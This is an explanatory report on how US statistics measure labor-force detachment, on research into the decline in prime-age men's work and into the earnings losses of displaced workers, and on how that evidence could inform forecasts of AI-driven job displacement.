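# Using Evidence on Labor-Force Detachment to Forecast Displacement by AI

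## What it means to be detached from the labor force

Labor-force detachment is a lasting absence from paid work in which a person has also stopped looking for it. It differs from unemployment, which official statistics limit to people who are looking for work or waiting to be recalled from a layoff. In October 2026, about 105 million Americans aged 16 and over neither worked nor looked for work, compared with 7.1 million unemployed, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). Most of the 105 million are retired, studying, ill or looking after someone, and only a small share are workers who have given up on finding a job.

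Economists have studied detachment from the labor force for decades, looking at men of prime working age who left the job market, people on disability benefits, workers whose plants closed, and towns that lost their main industry. Their findings can now also be used to forecast what would happen to people who lose their jobs to artificial intelligence. Some of those people would find other work and some would leave the labor force for good, and much of the social damage depends on how many leave. To use this evidence, a forecaster has to know what the statistics count and when someone who has lost a job stops being counted.

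### How the official survey sorts people

The US figures come from the Current Population Survey (CPS), which the Census Bureau runs every month for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Interviewers contact about 60,000 households and ask what each member did during one reference week, usually the week that includes the 12th. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *How the Government Measures Unemployment* sets out the order of the questions. Interviewers first ask whether the person did any work for pay or profit that week, or any unpaid work in a family business. They then ask whether the person was temporarily absent from a job, or laid off and expecting recall within six months. If none of these applies, they ask whether the person did anything to find work in the last four weeks, what exactly they did, and whether they could have started a job that week. Interviewers never ask whether anyone is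 unemployed, because a computer assigns each person's status from the answers.

A person is employed if they did at least one hour of paid work in the reference week, or at least 15 hours of unpaid work in a family firm. A person is unemployed if they had no job, were available for work, and made at least one active effort to find a job in the previous four weeks. People waiting to be recalled from a layoff don't need to have searched. An active effort is one that could produce an offer by itself, such as applying for a job or calling an employer. Reading job advertisements or taking a training course doesn't count. Everyone else is "not in the labor force", or a nonparticipant. Work takes priority over job search, and job search over any other activity, so a high-school student looking for an after-school job is unemployed.

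The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Concepts and Definitions (CPS)* gives the three rates built on these groups:

- unemployment rate = unemployed ÷ labor force (employed plus unemployed)
- labor force participation rate = labor force ÷ population
- employment-population ratio = employed ÷ population

"Population" means civilians aged 16 and over who live outside prisons, nursing homes and similar institutions, with no upper age limit. In October 2026 it was 275.7 million, of whom 163.6 million were employed. The unemployment rate was 4.1%, the participation rate was 61.9% and the employment-population ratio was 59.3%.

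Statisticians use the category NEET, short for "not in employment, education or training", mostly for people in their teens and twenties, because low participation at that age often just reflects schooling. It combines unemployed young people with young nonparticipants and leaves out anyone who is studying. The student looking for an after-school job is therefore not NEET, despite being unemployed. A 22-year-old who has finished school and is neither working nor looking for work is NEET, but counts as a nonparticipant rather than as unemployed.

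### One worker's route out of the unemployment rate

In a hypothetical case, Dana, aged 58, processes insurance claims until the office closes on the Wednesday of the March reference week. Dana worked on the Monday, so still counts as employed in the March figures.

From April, Dana sends out applications and is counted as unemployed. The employment-population ratio has already fallen slightly, but the participation rate has not changed. Dana sends the last application at the end of July, then keeps reading job advertisements and signs up for a spreadsheet course, but neither counts as an active job search. By the September reference week, more than four weeks have passed since the last application, so the counts of unemployed people and of people in the labor force each drop by one. The unemployment rate falls slightly, as it would if Dana had found work.

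Broader measures include Dana for a while longer. If Dana wants a job and could start one, but has stopped looking in the belief that no employer would hire a 58-year-old, the Bureau calls Dana a "discouraged worker", and U-4 adds that group. If Dana had stopped looking to care for a parent, the Bureau would use the term "marginally attached", which U-5 covers. U-6, the broadest measure, also includes people who work part time because they can't find full-time work. But all three measures include people who have stopped looking only if they searched for a job within the past 12 months. By the following September, Dana no longer meets that condition and appears only in a count of people outside the labor force who say they want a job.

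Suppose Dana then applies for disability benefits. Applying for or receiving them doesn't change Dana's CPS status, which depends only on the interview answers. A few years later Dana tells the interviewer "retired", and in the data looks just like a former colleague who had always planned to stop working at that age.

Of the three rates, only the employment-population ratio reflects Dana's lost job continuously from April onward. But the ratio is the same whether Dana is searching for work or has given up, so one also needs the participation rate to tell the two apart.

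The survey also loses information because of how it schedules interviews. A household answers for four months, is out of the sample for eight, answers for the same four calendar months a year later, and then leaves for good. If Dana's household had joined in March, interviewers would have called from March to June and again the next March to June, but never in the autumn, when the search ended. The published "duration of unemployment" doesn't supply the missing information, because it measures how many weeks people who are still looking for work have been looking without a break.

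### July 2026: a lower rate with fewer people at work

The same effect appeared in the national figures for July 2026. Employers cut 23,000 jobs, yet the unemployment rate fell from 4.2% to 4.1%. The Associated Press report *The economy has been weaker than we thought* (Wiseman, 2026) attributed the drop solely to Americans leaving the job market.

A shrinking labor force can lower the unemployment rate even when employment falls. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) reports that in July the number of unemployed people fell by 178,000, the number of employed people fell by 87,000, and the labor force shrank by 264,000. The unemployment rate fell from 4.19% to 4.09%. Had the labor force stayed at its June size, the same fall in employment would have raised the rate to 4.24%.

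Workers like Dana do not appear to have been giving up in large numbers. Teenagers accounted for 167,000 of the 178,000 drop in the number of unemployed people, and some of them had found jobs. The labor force shrank among teenagers and women aged 20 and over, but did not change among adult men. The number of people outside the labor force grew by 381,000, yet the number of them who wanted a job fell by 125,000, and the number of discouraged workers stayed flat at 476,000. Both of those numbers should have risen if many more workers had become discouraged.

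July's dip in the unemployment rate may also be just sampling error. The Bureau reported that unemployment "changed little", and it puts the 90% margin of error on a monthly change in the rate at about 0.3 percentage points, three times the size of the dip. (That margin is for a rate near 6%, so it is somewhat too wide for 2026.) A monthly change in household-survey employment needs to reach about 650,000 to be statistically significant.

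The fall in participation of about 0.9 percentage points between December 2025 and June 2026 is harder to dismiss. The St. Louis Fed's *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), by the economist Alexander Bick, attributes 43% of the fall, the largest part, to a correction to the population estimates. Each January the Bureau reweights the survey to new estimates, and in January 2026 the new ones raised the share of people over 65 by 0.62 points and cut the prime-age share by 0.51. About 84% of prime-age people participate, compared with about 19% of those over 65, so moving half a percent of the population from the prime-age group to the older one lowers the overall rate by roughly a third of a point, even if nobody changes what they do. Ordinary aging explained another 16% of the fall.

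Changes within age groups accounted for the other 41%, nearly all of it in June. Prime-age participation fell about 0.6 points that month, to 83.3%, and Bick found no monthly move of that size since January 1968 outside the early pandemic. The St. Louis Fed's *Flash Report* (2026) on June found a matching pattern in unemployment. The rate fell mainly because fewer people began looking for work and more unemployed people stopped, while rates of losing and finding jobs stayed near their averages. Bick's proposed test was whether the prime-age rate kept falling, but Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of the job site Indeed, reported that it was 83.4% in July. Overall participation rose from 61.4% in July to 61.9% in October, and J News Network's *U.S. Payrolls Fall 6,000 in November as Hiring Stalls, BLS Reports* (2026) gives 61.8% for November. Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment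 Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026) reported that unemployment fell again that month, to 4.0%, and the labor force shrank again, by about 178,000.

The prime-age participation rate over several months is a better guide to displacement by AI than the headline unemployment or participation rate. Unemployment can fall because people have stopped looking for work, and overall participation can fall for reasons unrelated to jobs.

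### Who is outside the labor force without being detached

Counting only people aged 25 to 54 excludes most students and most retirees. FRED's *Infra-Annual Labor Statistics*, a series in the St. Louis Fed's public database, shows 21.5 million Americans in this age range outside the labor force in the third quarter of 2025, about a fifth of all nonparticipants. But the age limit excludes Dana, who is 58, along with the retirees.

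Limiting the sample by age does not exclude caregivers. According to FlowingData's *Who is not working and why*, CPS interviewers ask nonparticipants for their main reason and then, unless the answer is retirement or inability to work, for their main activity. A parent who has spent ten years at home usually did not leave the labor force because an employer closed. But some people lose a job and then start caring for grandchildren, and their answer may be truthful yet leave out the job loss. A forecaster therefore needs to know what happened before they left the labor force, which a single interview seldom reveals.

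Early retirement raises the same difficulty and another. A displaced 60-year-old with a good pension may be content. That person has left the labor force for the purpose of forecasting employment or tax revenue, but perhaps shouldn't be counted in a forecast of distress. It seems best to keep the two counts separate.

Study and short breaks differ from detachment mainly in that they end, and many people enter or leave the labor force each month. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor force status flows by sex, October 2026* (2026) shows that of the 7.1 million people unemployed in September, 1.9 million had jobs a month later, 1.6 million had left the labor force, and the rest were still unemployed. Over the same month, 5.0 million people moved from outside the labor force into a job without being counted as unemployed in either month. A single month of nonparticipation is therefore weak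 evidence of detachment. A year is a sensible minimum for calling someone detached, though any cutoff is partly arbitrary.

### From exposure to social effects

A forecast of detachment caused by AI has to pass through a series of steps, and different data inform each one.

| Link | What the forecast needs | Main data | Chief weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Number of workers whose tasks AI could do or speed up | Task descriptions of occupations, joined to employment counts | Measures potential, not job loss |
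| Job loss | Share of them who lose their jobs as a result | Employer surveys of layoffs, CPS counts of job losers, payroll records | Rarely identifies AI as the cause |
| Reemployment or exit | Share of those who stop looking instead of finding work | Surveys of displaced workers, CPS monthly flows | Short follow-up |
| Duration | Share of those still out years later | Earnings records linked over time, disability rolls | Describes past shocks |
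| Well-being | Change in health, daily life and satisfaction | Time diaries, well-being surveys, death records | Lost income and lost work arrive together |
| Politics | Change in votes and attitudes | Election results by county or commuting zone, voter surveys | Often describes places, not people |

Studies that follow displaced workers in particular are a much better source for the exit share than the monthly flows, where it is 22% (1.6 million out of 7.1 million). Fewer than half of the unemployed in October had lost a job or finished a temporary one. The others had quit, were returning after time away, or were looking for their first job. Also, many who leave the labor force in one month are back the next.

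**Every number in this paragraph is invented, to show how the steps in the chain multiply.** If 10 million people work in highly exposed occupations and 10% of them lose their jobs to AI over three years, 1 million workers are displaced. If 30% of those workers exit, 300,000 leave the labor force. If 40% of those who leave are still out two years later, 120,000 are detached. If a quarter of the detached suffer a severe and lasting fall in well-being, that is 30,000 people.

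Such a forecast is fragile because it multiplies four guessed percentages. If each could be half or double the guess, the forecast ranges from under 2,000 people to 480,000. The harm would also be hard to see in national totals. One million job losses over three years is about 28,000 a month, whereas US employers made 1.8 million layoffs and discharges in June 2026, according to the Fed Prime Rate's *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey July 2026* (2026), a copy of an official release. And 120,000 detached workers would lower the participation rate by about 0.04 percentage points, about as much as aging lowers it every two months.

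The links also depend on one another. When many people in one town lose their jobs at once, each has a worse chance of finding another, so the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force probably rises with the rate of job loss. Some displaced workers would have left the labor force in those years anyway, and a careful forecaster subtracts them. Political effects don't fit the multiplication, because neighbors who kept their jobs also vote.

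The chain leaves out people whom employers never hire. If firms respond to AI by leaving entry-level posts unfilled, nobody is displaced. A graduate who keeps applying is counted among the unemployed as a "new entrant", a group of 778,000 in October 2026, while one who stops applying is counted only among NEETs.

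## Why more prime-age men neither work nor look for work

The longest record of Americans leaving the labor force is for men aged 25 to 54. In the 1950s, an average of only 2.9% of them neither worked nor looked for work. By 2023 the share was 10.9%, according to *Pulled Out or Pushed Out?*, a 2025 San Francisco Fed working paper by Bengali, Daly and colleagues. If prime-age men had participated in 2023 at the 1960 rate, about 5 million more of them would have been in the labor force.

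The share has changed little since. The American Institute for Boys and Men's *What's really going on with men and work?* (2026) gives a participation rate of 89% for 2025, which leaves about 11% outside the labor force. In April 2026, 87% of prime-age men had a job, and the other 13% were either unemployed or outside the labor force.

Economists have argued for decades over whether more prime-age men left the labor force mainly because employers needed fewer workers or because benefits, family life or attitudes changed. The rise is a precedent for displacement by AI if employers needing fewer workers caused most of it, but a much weaker one if men left for the other reasons.

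### Which men left

Labor-force participation among prime-age men differs most by education. By 2023, about 16% of those with no schooling beyond high school were outside the labor force, compared with 6% of college graduates.

Nonparticipation also differs by race. Bengali and colleagues found that between the late 1970s and 2023, it rose from about 11% to 16% among Black men, from 5% to 10% among white men, and from 7% to 9% among Hispanic men, many of whom had immigrated to work. The figures for Black men are too low because the CPS leaves out prisoners. Including prisoners lowers the 2014 employment rate of Black men aged 20 to 39 from about 66% to 62%, and that of white men by only one point, according to a calculation cited in Abraham and Kearney's *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio* (2020).

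Nonparticipation rises steadily with age among prime-age men with a high school education or less. Among college graduates, it is highest in the late twenties, when some are still studying, and lowest in the late thirties. Age doesn't explain the rise over time, because each generation has mostly had higher nonparticipation than the one before it at the same age. At 25, Millennials (born 1981 to 1996) with a high school education or less were 9.4 percentage points more likely to be out of the labor force than baby boomers (born 1946 to 1964) with the same schooling had been. The gap among college graduates was 3.2 points. By age 40, the gaps had narrowed to 6 points for the less educated group and 2.3 points for graduates.

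### The labor demand explanation

The demand explanation is that many of the jobs less-educated men used to hold have disappeared. US manufacturing employment fell from about 17.3 million in 1999 to 12.7 million in 2018. Manufacturing's share of men's jobs fell from 28.5% in 1979 to 12.8% in 2024, according to the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Imports, especially from China, replaced some of what these men made, and industrial robots took over some of the remaining work.

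Wages can help distinguish a fall in demand for workers from a fall in supply. When employers want fewer of a certain kind of worker, both wages and employment should fall for that group. If men had instead become less willing to work, employers would have had to compete for those who were left, and wages should have risen. Abraham and Kearney cite the economist Robert Moffitt, who found that falling wages could explain much of the drop in men's employment between 1999 and 2007. The same was true for married women and for single women without children, but not for single mothers, whose wages rose while their employment fell.

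The account also depends on men leaving the labor force when pay falls, rather than accepting less. Most people have a wage below which they won't take a job, and a man whose best offer falls below that wage stops looking.

In 2016 President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers blamed technology, automation and globalization for the decline in prime-age men's labor-force participation, and rejected the idea that men were choosing not to work. The Institute for Family Studies' *Scarred Boys, Idle Men* disputes that lower pay explains the decline, because men's median wage, adjusted for inflation, has stagnated since the 1960s but has not fallen. It is hard to see why pay would drive men out of the labor force if it is no worse than when nearly all of them worked.

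But the median man is not the one who left. Pinghui Wu studied men without degrees for the Boston Fed in 2022, and Ma (2026), in *Why men keep dropping out of the labor force*, reports the main results. Since 1980 the weekly earnings of men without a degree have fallen 17% after inflation, while those of college-educated men have risen 20%. Wu's explanation is partly about status: a job that pays far less than the jobs of better-educated men of the same age brings less standing, and so less reason to keep it. By Wu's estimate the drop in earnings raised these men's likelihood of leaving the labor force by nearly half a percentage point, or 44% of the total increase in their exit rate. (That is 44% of the increase in exits among men without degrees. It is not 44% of the rise in nonparticipation among all men.)

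Wu's result is hard to classify as a demand or a supply explanation, because employers changed relative pay and men then decided that the work was no longer worth it.

### Abraham and Kearney's accounting

Abraham and Kearney's review is the most careful attempt to estimate how much each cause contributed. It covers men and women aged 16 and over and tracks the employment-population ratio, which fell from 64.3% in 1999 to 60.4% in 2018 (3.8 points when calculated from unrounded figures). For each suspected cause, Abraham and Kearney looked for a credible estimate of its effect on employment, then multiplied that by how much the cause had changed over the period.

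To estimate the effect of imprisonment, for example, they began with about 6.5 million working-age former prisoners and assumed that 60% of them had served time because of tougher sentencing policy. For the effect on work, they used a study of Harris County, Texas, where courts assign defendants at random to courtrooms that differ in how readily they send people to prison. A sentence of two years or more cut the chance of having a job later by 39 percentage points among people with solid earnings beforehand, and by 11 points among those who had earned little. Adding up the groups, they estimated that imprisonment had reduced the number of people working by about 307,000, which lowered the employment ratio by 0.12 percentage points.

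| Factor | Estimated reduction in the employment-population ratio, 1999–2018 |
|---|---|
| Import competition from China | 0.92 points |
| Industrial robots | 0.43 points |
| Disability benefits (SSDI and veterans' compensation) | 0.17 points |
| More people with prison records | 0.12 points |
| Higher minimum wages | 0.10 points |
| Food stamps, public health insurance, tax credits for low earners, lack of family leave, immigration | About zero |
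| Child care problems, better leisure options such as video games, social norms, opioids, occupational licensing, mismatch and other frictions | Unclear |

Trade and robots account for 1.35 of the 1.74 points that Abraham and Kearney could quantify, so most of the measured effect comes from the demand side. They could not quantify several of the leading possible supply-side causes, whose effects are unclear but not necessarily small.

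The quantified factors total 1.74 points and appear to explain about two-thirds of the 2.7 points that falling employment among people under 55 took off the ratio. This share is rough, since some of the factors also kept older people out of work. *'Nobody Wants to Work Anymore'* (Levin and Vidart, 2025) instead compares the 1.74 points with the ratio's overall decline of 3.8 points and concludes that economists can explain less than half of it. But 3.8 points is a net figure. The aging of the population alone would have lowered the ratio by that much, and rising employment among older people, together with interactions between these changes, offset most of the further 2.7-point loss.

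Abraham and Kearney stress that the causes can't be separated. Without disability benefits, fewer of the workers who lost jobs to imports would have left the labor force, so the same person can be counted under both causes. Many of the estimates also come from comparing places that a shock hit harder with places that it hit less, which gives little direct evidence about the national total. Abraham and Kearney are more confident in their ranking of the causes than in the exact size of each one.

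The table also leaves out about two-thirds of the rise in nonparticipation among prime-age men since the 1950s, because the rate was already 8.3% in 1999. Abraham and Kearney warn that the causes from the 1970s to the 1990s may have been different.

### The labor supply explanations

Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, is the best-known proponent of the view that men withdrew from work. In *Men Without Work* (2016), he argued that public benefits, above all disability benefits, made it possible to live without a job, and that changing norms made it acceptable.

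There is a good deal to be said for this. The decline went on through booms as well as recessions. Comparing only years near the top of a boom, when jobs were easiest to find, men's prime-age participation was 94.4% in 1979, 93.7% in 1989, 91.6% in 2000, 90.9% in 2007 and 89.1% in 2019. Other rich countries also faced Chinese imports and new machines, yet the Economic Policy Institute notes that prime-age men's participation fell less there. And unmarried men are 7 to 10 points more likely to be out of the labor force than married men of the same generation, even after Bengali and colleagues adjust for education, race, age and state. Married and unmarried men face much the same employers, so the gap suggests that what a man needs the money for matters as well. (It could also be that men without steady work are less likely to marry.)

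Skeptics of the benefits explanation argue that the measured effects are too small. In Abraham and Kearney's table, disability programs account for 0.17 points of the decline, and food stamps and public health insurance for roughly none. Researchers disagree about how strongly disability benefits discourage work, but even estimates much larger than Abraham and Kearney's would leave most of the decline to other causes.

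The argument from norms is harder to test. Remy Levin, the economist who wrote the 2025 paper with Daniela Vidart, said in Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026) that not working becomes easier when it is more acceptable not to work or to stay with one's parents. That seems right, but job losses can also change norms. In a town where a third of the men have lost their work, being out of work soon stops being shameful. Anyone who measured attitudes there could easily conclude that the change in attitudes had caused the joblessness, when it had resulted from it.

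The international comparison is also inconclusive, because the United States differs from other countries in more than its benefits and norms. For example, its incarceration rate rose from 220 per 100,000 residents in 1980 to 756 in 2008.

Another supply explanation is that many of these men are not well enough to work. The economist Alan Krueger made this case in 2017, pointing to pain and poor health among men outside the labor force. Bengali and colleagues report Krueger's finding that 34% of prime-age men outside the labor force had a disability, compared with 3% to 6% of those working or looking for work. Disability is also the reason these men give most often.

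Health explains which men are out of the labor force much better than it explains why their number grew. Among prime-age male nonparticipants, 46% gave disability as their main reason in 1994 and 38% did in 2023. Multiplying these shares by each year's nonparticipation rate shows that men who were out mainly because of disability went from about 3.8% of all prime-age men to about 4.1%, which accounts for roughly a seventh of the total rise in nonparticipation. These answers, like caregivers' answers, can also leave out an earlier job loss. The American Institute for Boys and Men points out that a man may report a disability after losing his job for some other reason.

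Cause and effect are also hard to separate for opioids. Use of opioid painkillers is higher where fewer people work, but Abraham and Kearney judged the evidence too speculative to say how much their supply reduced employment and how much joblessness increased demand for them.

### Push and pull across generations

Bengali and colleagues instead compared generations. Using CPS interviews from 1976 to 2023, they estimated how a man's chance of being outside the labor force varied with his age, background and state. They then added measures of what might "push" men out (disability, or skills that employers no longer want) or "pull" them out (study, or looking after family). They present the results as descriptive, not causal.

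Being in school accounts for a large part of the gap in nonparticipation between Millennial and baby-boomer men in their twenties, but for almost none of it by age 40. Most of these students will presumably work later, so this part of the rise is not detachment from the labor force.

They also broke down the gap between Millennials and Generation X (born 1965 to 1980) at ages 25 to 42, when 10.9% of Millennials and 8.0% of Generation X were out of the labor force. Differences in the two generations' measured characteristics account for about 80% of this 2.9-point gap. Skills contribute the most (41%), followed by demographic characteristics such as marriage (24%) and caretaking (10%). The generosity of disability insurance contributes less than 1%.

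The 10% labeled "caretaking" comes mostly from Millennial men having fewer children. Men with children are more likely to be in the labor force, so a generation with fewer fathers participates less. There is also some sign of fathers staying home when a partner works, and it has grown stronger, but it isn't the main reason for the 10%.

"Skills mismatch" is mostly a measure of labor demand. It combines men's education with the share of jobs in manufacturing, mining and construction in their state, and with the gap between the average wage and the minimum wage. The finding therefore doesn't contradict Abraham and Kearney's view that growing mismatch probably did not matter much. They used the word for vacancies that employers can't fill because the available workers have the wrong skills.

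The breakdown's model also includes a term for differences between the generations that the data don't measure. By itself, that term would have raised Millennial nonparticipation by several times the actual gap, but other estimated changes, some of them very imprecise, offset it. The 41% attributed to skills is therefore best read as a sign that skills matter more than the other measured factors.

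Some of the rise may not be detachment. John Coglianese, in *The Rise of In-and-Outs* (2018), pointed to a growing number of prime-age men who leave the labor force temporarily and come back. If 10% of men are out in an average month, they could be the same 10% all year, or 60% of men could each be taking two months off. A forecaster who counted the whole 10.9% as detached would overstate the precedent. In 2024, New York Fed economists Jaison Abel and Richard Deitz counted only people who had been out for at least a year and still found a long-term rise in detachment, with some recent improvement as fewer people were out because of illness or disability.

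### Boys who grow up around falling wages

Levin and Vidart propose that weak demand for men's labor in one generation reduces the supply in the next, because boys who see the men around them earn little conclude that work doesn't pay and act on that belief as adults.

To test this, they followed 4,308 American-born men, born between 1961 and 1994, in a survey that interviews the same families over decades. For each man, they averaged the hourly wage of all men in his state of birth from the year he was born to the year of the interview. For a man born in Iowa in 1981 and interviewed in 2010, this is Iowa's average male wage over those 30 years. They then compared each man with himself at different times, after removing the effects of anything that affected all men from his state in a given year. A man can't choose where he is born, and his own choices can't move a state's average wage, so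 this method is more persuasive than a simple comparison of rich and poor states.

Men whose lifetime average was 33 cents higher were 10 percentage points more likely to be in the labor force. The estimate was similar, 11 points, for men who left their home state before age 18, even though they faced employers in a different state. The estimate was more than twice as large for Black men as for white men. In a new version of the paper, Levin and Vidart (2026) add that childhood years drive the effect and that the same experiences shape what men say they expect from the labor market.

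The size of the effect is hard to believe. The estimate links 33 cents, a little over 1% of the average wage in the sample, to a 10-point difference in participation, which is more than the entire rise in men's nonparticipation since the 1950s. Lifetime averages in the sample commonly differ by $2.50 between men. At the same rate, that would imply a difference in participation of about 75 points, which is impossible when more than nine in ten of the men participate. The estimate can only apply to small changes within one man's life, if it applies at all. The direction of the effect is more credible, especially given the result for men who moved as children.

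### What strong labor markets brought back

Much of the pessimistic research dates from the mid-2010s, when the job market had not yet recovered from the 2008 recession. The Economic Policy Institute argues that researchers at the time mistook some of the effects of a long slump for a permanent trend. Prime-age participation for men and women together fell from 84.0% in 2000 to 80.8% in 2015, then rose to 83.6% in 2024, about its level in 2001.

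Women account for most of that recovery, and their participation rate reached a record 77.9% in 2024. Men's rate fell from 91.6% in 2000 to 88.2% in 2014, then rose to 89.3% in 2024, regaining about a third of the loss. Men without a degree regained only about a fifth. Black men regained almost all of their loss, with a rate that fell from 84.3% in 2000 to 80.3% in 2012 and rose to 84.2% in 2024.

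Many men who had seemed lost to the labor force returned after 2014, when employers started hiring, even though benefits and norms had not reversed. This is hard to explain if men simply no longer want to work. Yet a decade in which unemployment averaged 4.7% did not return participation among men as a whole to its 2007 level, let alone its 1979 level. A strong job market seems able to halt the decline and undo the most recent part of it.

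### Which causes AI could reproduce

Of the possible causes, AI could most plainly reproduce a fall in demand for a particular kind of worker. Trade and robots account for about three-quarters of the decline in employment that Abraham and Kearney could quantify, so the causes economists understand best are also the most relevant to AI. Robots are the closer parallel, and their estimated effect was less than half that of Chinese imports. AI's effect could be larger, because AI can do many more kinds of work than an industrial robot.

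AI could also widen pay gaps. If Wu is right that people's decisions to work depend on how their pay compares with that of others their age, wider gaps would push some people out of the labor force even if their own wages held steady.

Other causes have little to do with AI. They include longer schooling, later marriage, fewer children, prison records, higher minimum wages and the supply of opioids. Few accounts mention the shrinking of the armed forces, which were equivalent to 14% of the prime-age male population in 1967 and less than 4% after 2000. This left fewer military jobs for men without degrees. A forecast should include all of these causes in its baseline, the path that participation would have followed without AI.

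Poor health and disability benefits fall somewhere in between. AI won't cause back injuries, but it may eliminate the one job that a person with a bad back could still do, and benefits then affect whether that person keeps looking for work. Health and benefits therefore change the share of displaced workers who leave the labor force, but not the number who lose their jobs.

Beliefs about work are the cause of detachment that a forecast is most likely to miss. Levin told Marketplace that young men who read online that there won't be any jobs may see no point in pursuing one, which could lower participation before AI displaces anyone. A forecast could easily attribute too much of this detachment to AI, since the share of young men who were neither in school nor looking for work had already doubled, from 4% to 8%, between 1990 and 2024. Childhood experience would affect participation much later.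 A boy who is eight in 2026 and watches the adults around him lose their jobs turns 25 in 2043. Any count of displaced workers would omit him, as it would omit graduates whom employers never hire.

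## What happens to workers after they lose a job

Research on prime-age men starts with people who are already outside the labor force and works back to possible causes. Economists who study displaced workers instead start when people lose a job and follow them for years, which shows more directly how many leave the labor force and how long the damage lasts.

Most job loss is ordinary turnover. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) reports that American employers laid off about 7% of their workers every quarter between 1990 and 2011. Many of those layoffs, perhaps most, caused little hardship. Studies of displacement focus on people who permanently lose an established job.

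Scarring and leaving the labor force are separate outcomes. A machinist who moves to a warehouse job at two-thirds of the pay is scarred but still in the labor force, while someone who is content to retire early has left it but may not be much worse off.

### Comparing workers who lost jobs with workers who kept them

The standard method compares many years of earnings records for workers who lost their jobs and similar workers who kept theirs. Davis and von Wachter used Social Security records to find men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. They counted a man as displaced if he left while his firm's workforce was shrinking by at least 30% over two years, with no quick rebound. Including only mass layoffs excludes most people who quit or were fired for poor work. They compared the displaced men with similar men at similar firms who stayed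 with their employer that year and for the next two.

The estimated loss is the difference between the change in displaced workers' earnings and the change in earnings of similar workers who kept their jobs. Suppose a displaced machinist's pay falls from $50,000 to $42,000 over five years, while similar workers' pay rises from $50,000 to $54,000 (invented numbers). The machinist's pay fell by $8,000, or 16%, but the estimated loss is $12,000, or 24% of the old salary.

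*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) was the first well-known study of this kind. It followed long-serving workers who left struggling firms in Pennsylvania in the 1980s and found long-term losses averaging 25% a year. Earnings began to fall before the job ended, so comparing new pay only with the final year's pay understates the loss. Losses varied only slightly with age and sex, and more with the local job market and the worker's old industry.

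Pennsylvania's economy was weak at the time, and Davis and von Wachter found smaller losses nationally. Still, they estimate that a mass layoff in an average year reduces the present value of a man's future earnings by 12%. The best standard economic model of job search they tested produces a loss less than a quarter as large as the data show, so a forecaster who relied on such a model would greatly underestimate how much displaced workers lose.

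The comparison group may exaggerate the loss somewhat. People who stay with one employer for three more years are unusually secure, since some workers would have quit or lost their jobs anyway. But Davis and von Wachter report that the results hold under different rules for how stable the comparison workers had to be.

These earnings figures include people who earned nothing, so they combine the effects of joblessness and lower pay. Most of the lasting loss seems to come from lower wages or shorter hours in later jobs. The median displaced worker lost about as much as the average one, and the median loss lasted longer. If most of the loss came from a minority who never worked again, the average loss would be much larger than the median.

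### Losing a job in a recession

Men who lost their jobs in a recession earned 39% less in the first year than they otherwise would have, compared with 25% less for those who lost them in an expansion. Ten to twenty years later, the gap was still 15% to 20% for men who lost their jobs in a recession and about 10% for those who lost them in an expansion.

Davis and von Wachter also added up 20 years of losses, discounting later losses by 5% a year. The total was 1.4 years of previous earnings for workers laid off when the national unemployment rate was below 6%, and 2.8 years for those laid off when it was above 8%. For the more recent layoffs, they extrapolated the later years. But the unemployment rate explains only about a fifth of the variation between years in how much men had lost by the third year.

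Unemployment is about 4% in late 2026, so a worker who loses a job to AI now would belong in the group with milder losses. That would change if AI displaced enough people to raise the unemployment rate, or if employers adopted AI fastest during a recession.

### How many find work again

The Displaced Worker Survey is a set of questions added to the Current Population Survey every other January. It covers people aged 20 and over who lost a job in the previous three calendar years because their employer closed or moved, had too little work, or abolished their position. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) reports 7.4 million such people in the newest round, of whom 3.3 million had held the job for at least three years.

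Of those 3.3 million, 66.1% had a job again in January 2026, 18.3% were unemployed and 15.7% were outside the labor force. These outcomes differed greatly by age. The table includes figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2024) for comparison and to show nonparticipation by age.

| Age | Reemployed, January 2026 | Reemployed, January 2024 | Not in the labor force, January 2024 |
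|---|---|---|---|
| 25–54 | 72.9% | 74.5% | 8.8% |
| 55–64 | 57.3% | 55.3% | 28.6% |
| 65 and over | 38.6% | 34.4% | 52.5% |
| All, 20 and over | 66.1% | 65.7% | 18.2% |

Only 8.8% of displaced prime-age workers were outside the labor force, compared with about 16% of all prime-age Americans, probably because people who have held a job for three years are already more attached to work than the average person. The survey has no comparison group of workers who kept their jobs, so it can't show how many of the displaced workers who left the labor force would have left anyway.

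These rates have other limitations. The survey mixes people who lost a job three years ago with people who lost one last month and have hardly had time to give up looking for work. Rates for small groups also vary a lot between surveys. Among displaced men aged 55 to 64, the share outside the labor force fell from 36.6% in January 2024 to 19.6% in January 2026, so it would be risky to base a forecast on either figure alone.

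Whether workers displaced by AI leave the labor force may depend partly on how they lose their jobs. A firm that automates a task is more likely to abolish a position than to close. In January 2024, 22.6% of workers whose position or shift had been abolished were outside the labor force, compared with 15.0% of those whose employer had closed or moved. Part of this gap may reflect age, since abolished positions made up a larger share of job losses among workers aged 55 to 64 than among younger ones. Abolished positions also rose from 37.5% of job losses among long-tenured displaced workers in the 2024 survey to 44.4% in the 2026 survey.

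Many workers who find a new job after losing one earn less than before. In January 2026, about 49% of those who went from one full-time job to another earned at least as much as they had before, down from 62% two years earlier. A deep recession also makes it harder to find any job. In January 2010, only 49% of long-tenured displaced workers were employed.

### When technology changes the old job

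Job loss reduces earnings more when technology has changed the worker's old occupation. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, Braxton and Taska (2023) attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. They used online job advertisements to measure how much employers' demand for computer and software skills grew in each occupation between 2007 and 2017, then compared this growth with the pay changes that displaced workers reported in the official survey.

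Displaced workers from the occupations that changed fastest lost the most pay. Braxton and Taska report that the effect comes from people who switched occupations. For example, an employer still wants a bookkeeper, but one who can use new software. A displaced bookkeeper who can't use it takes a lower-paid job that needs only the old skills. This is evidence about scarring, not exit from the labor force, because the percentage change in pay can be measured only for people who found new jobs.

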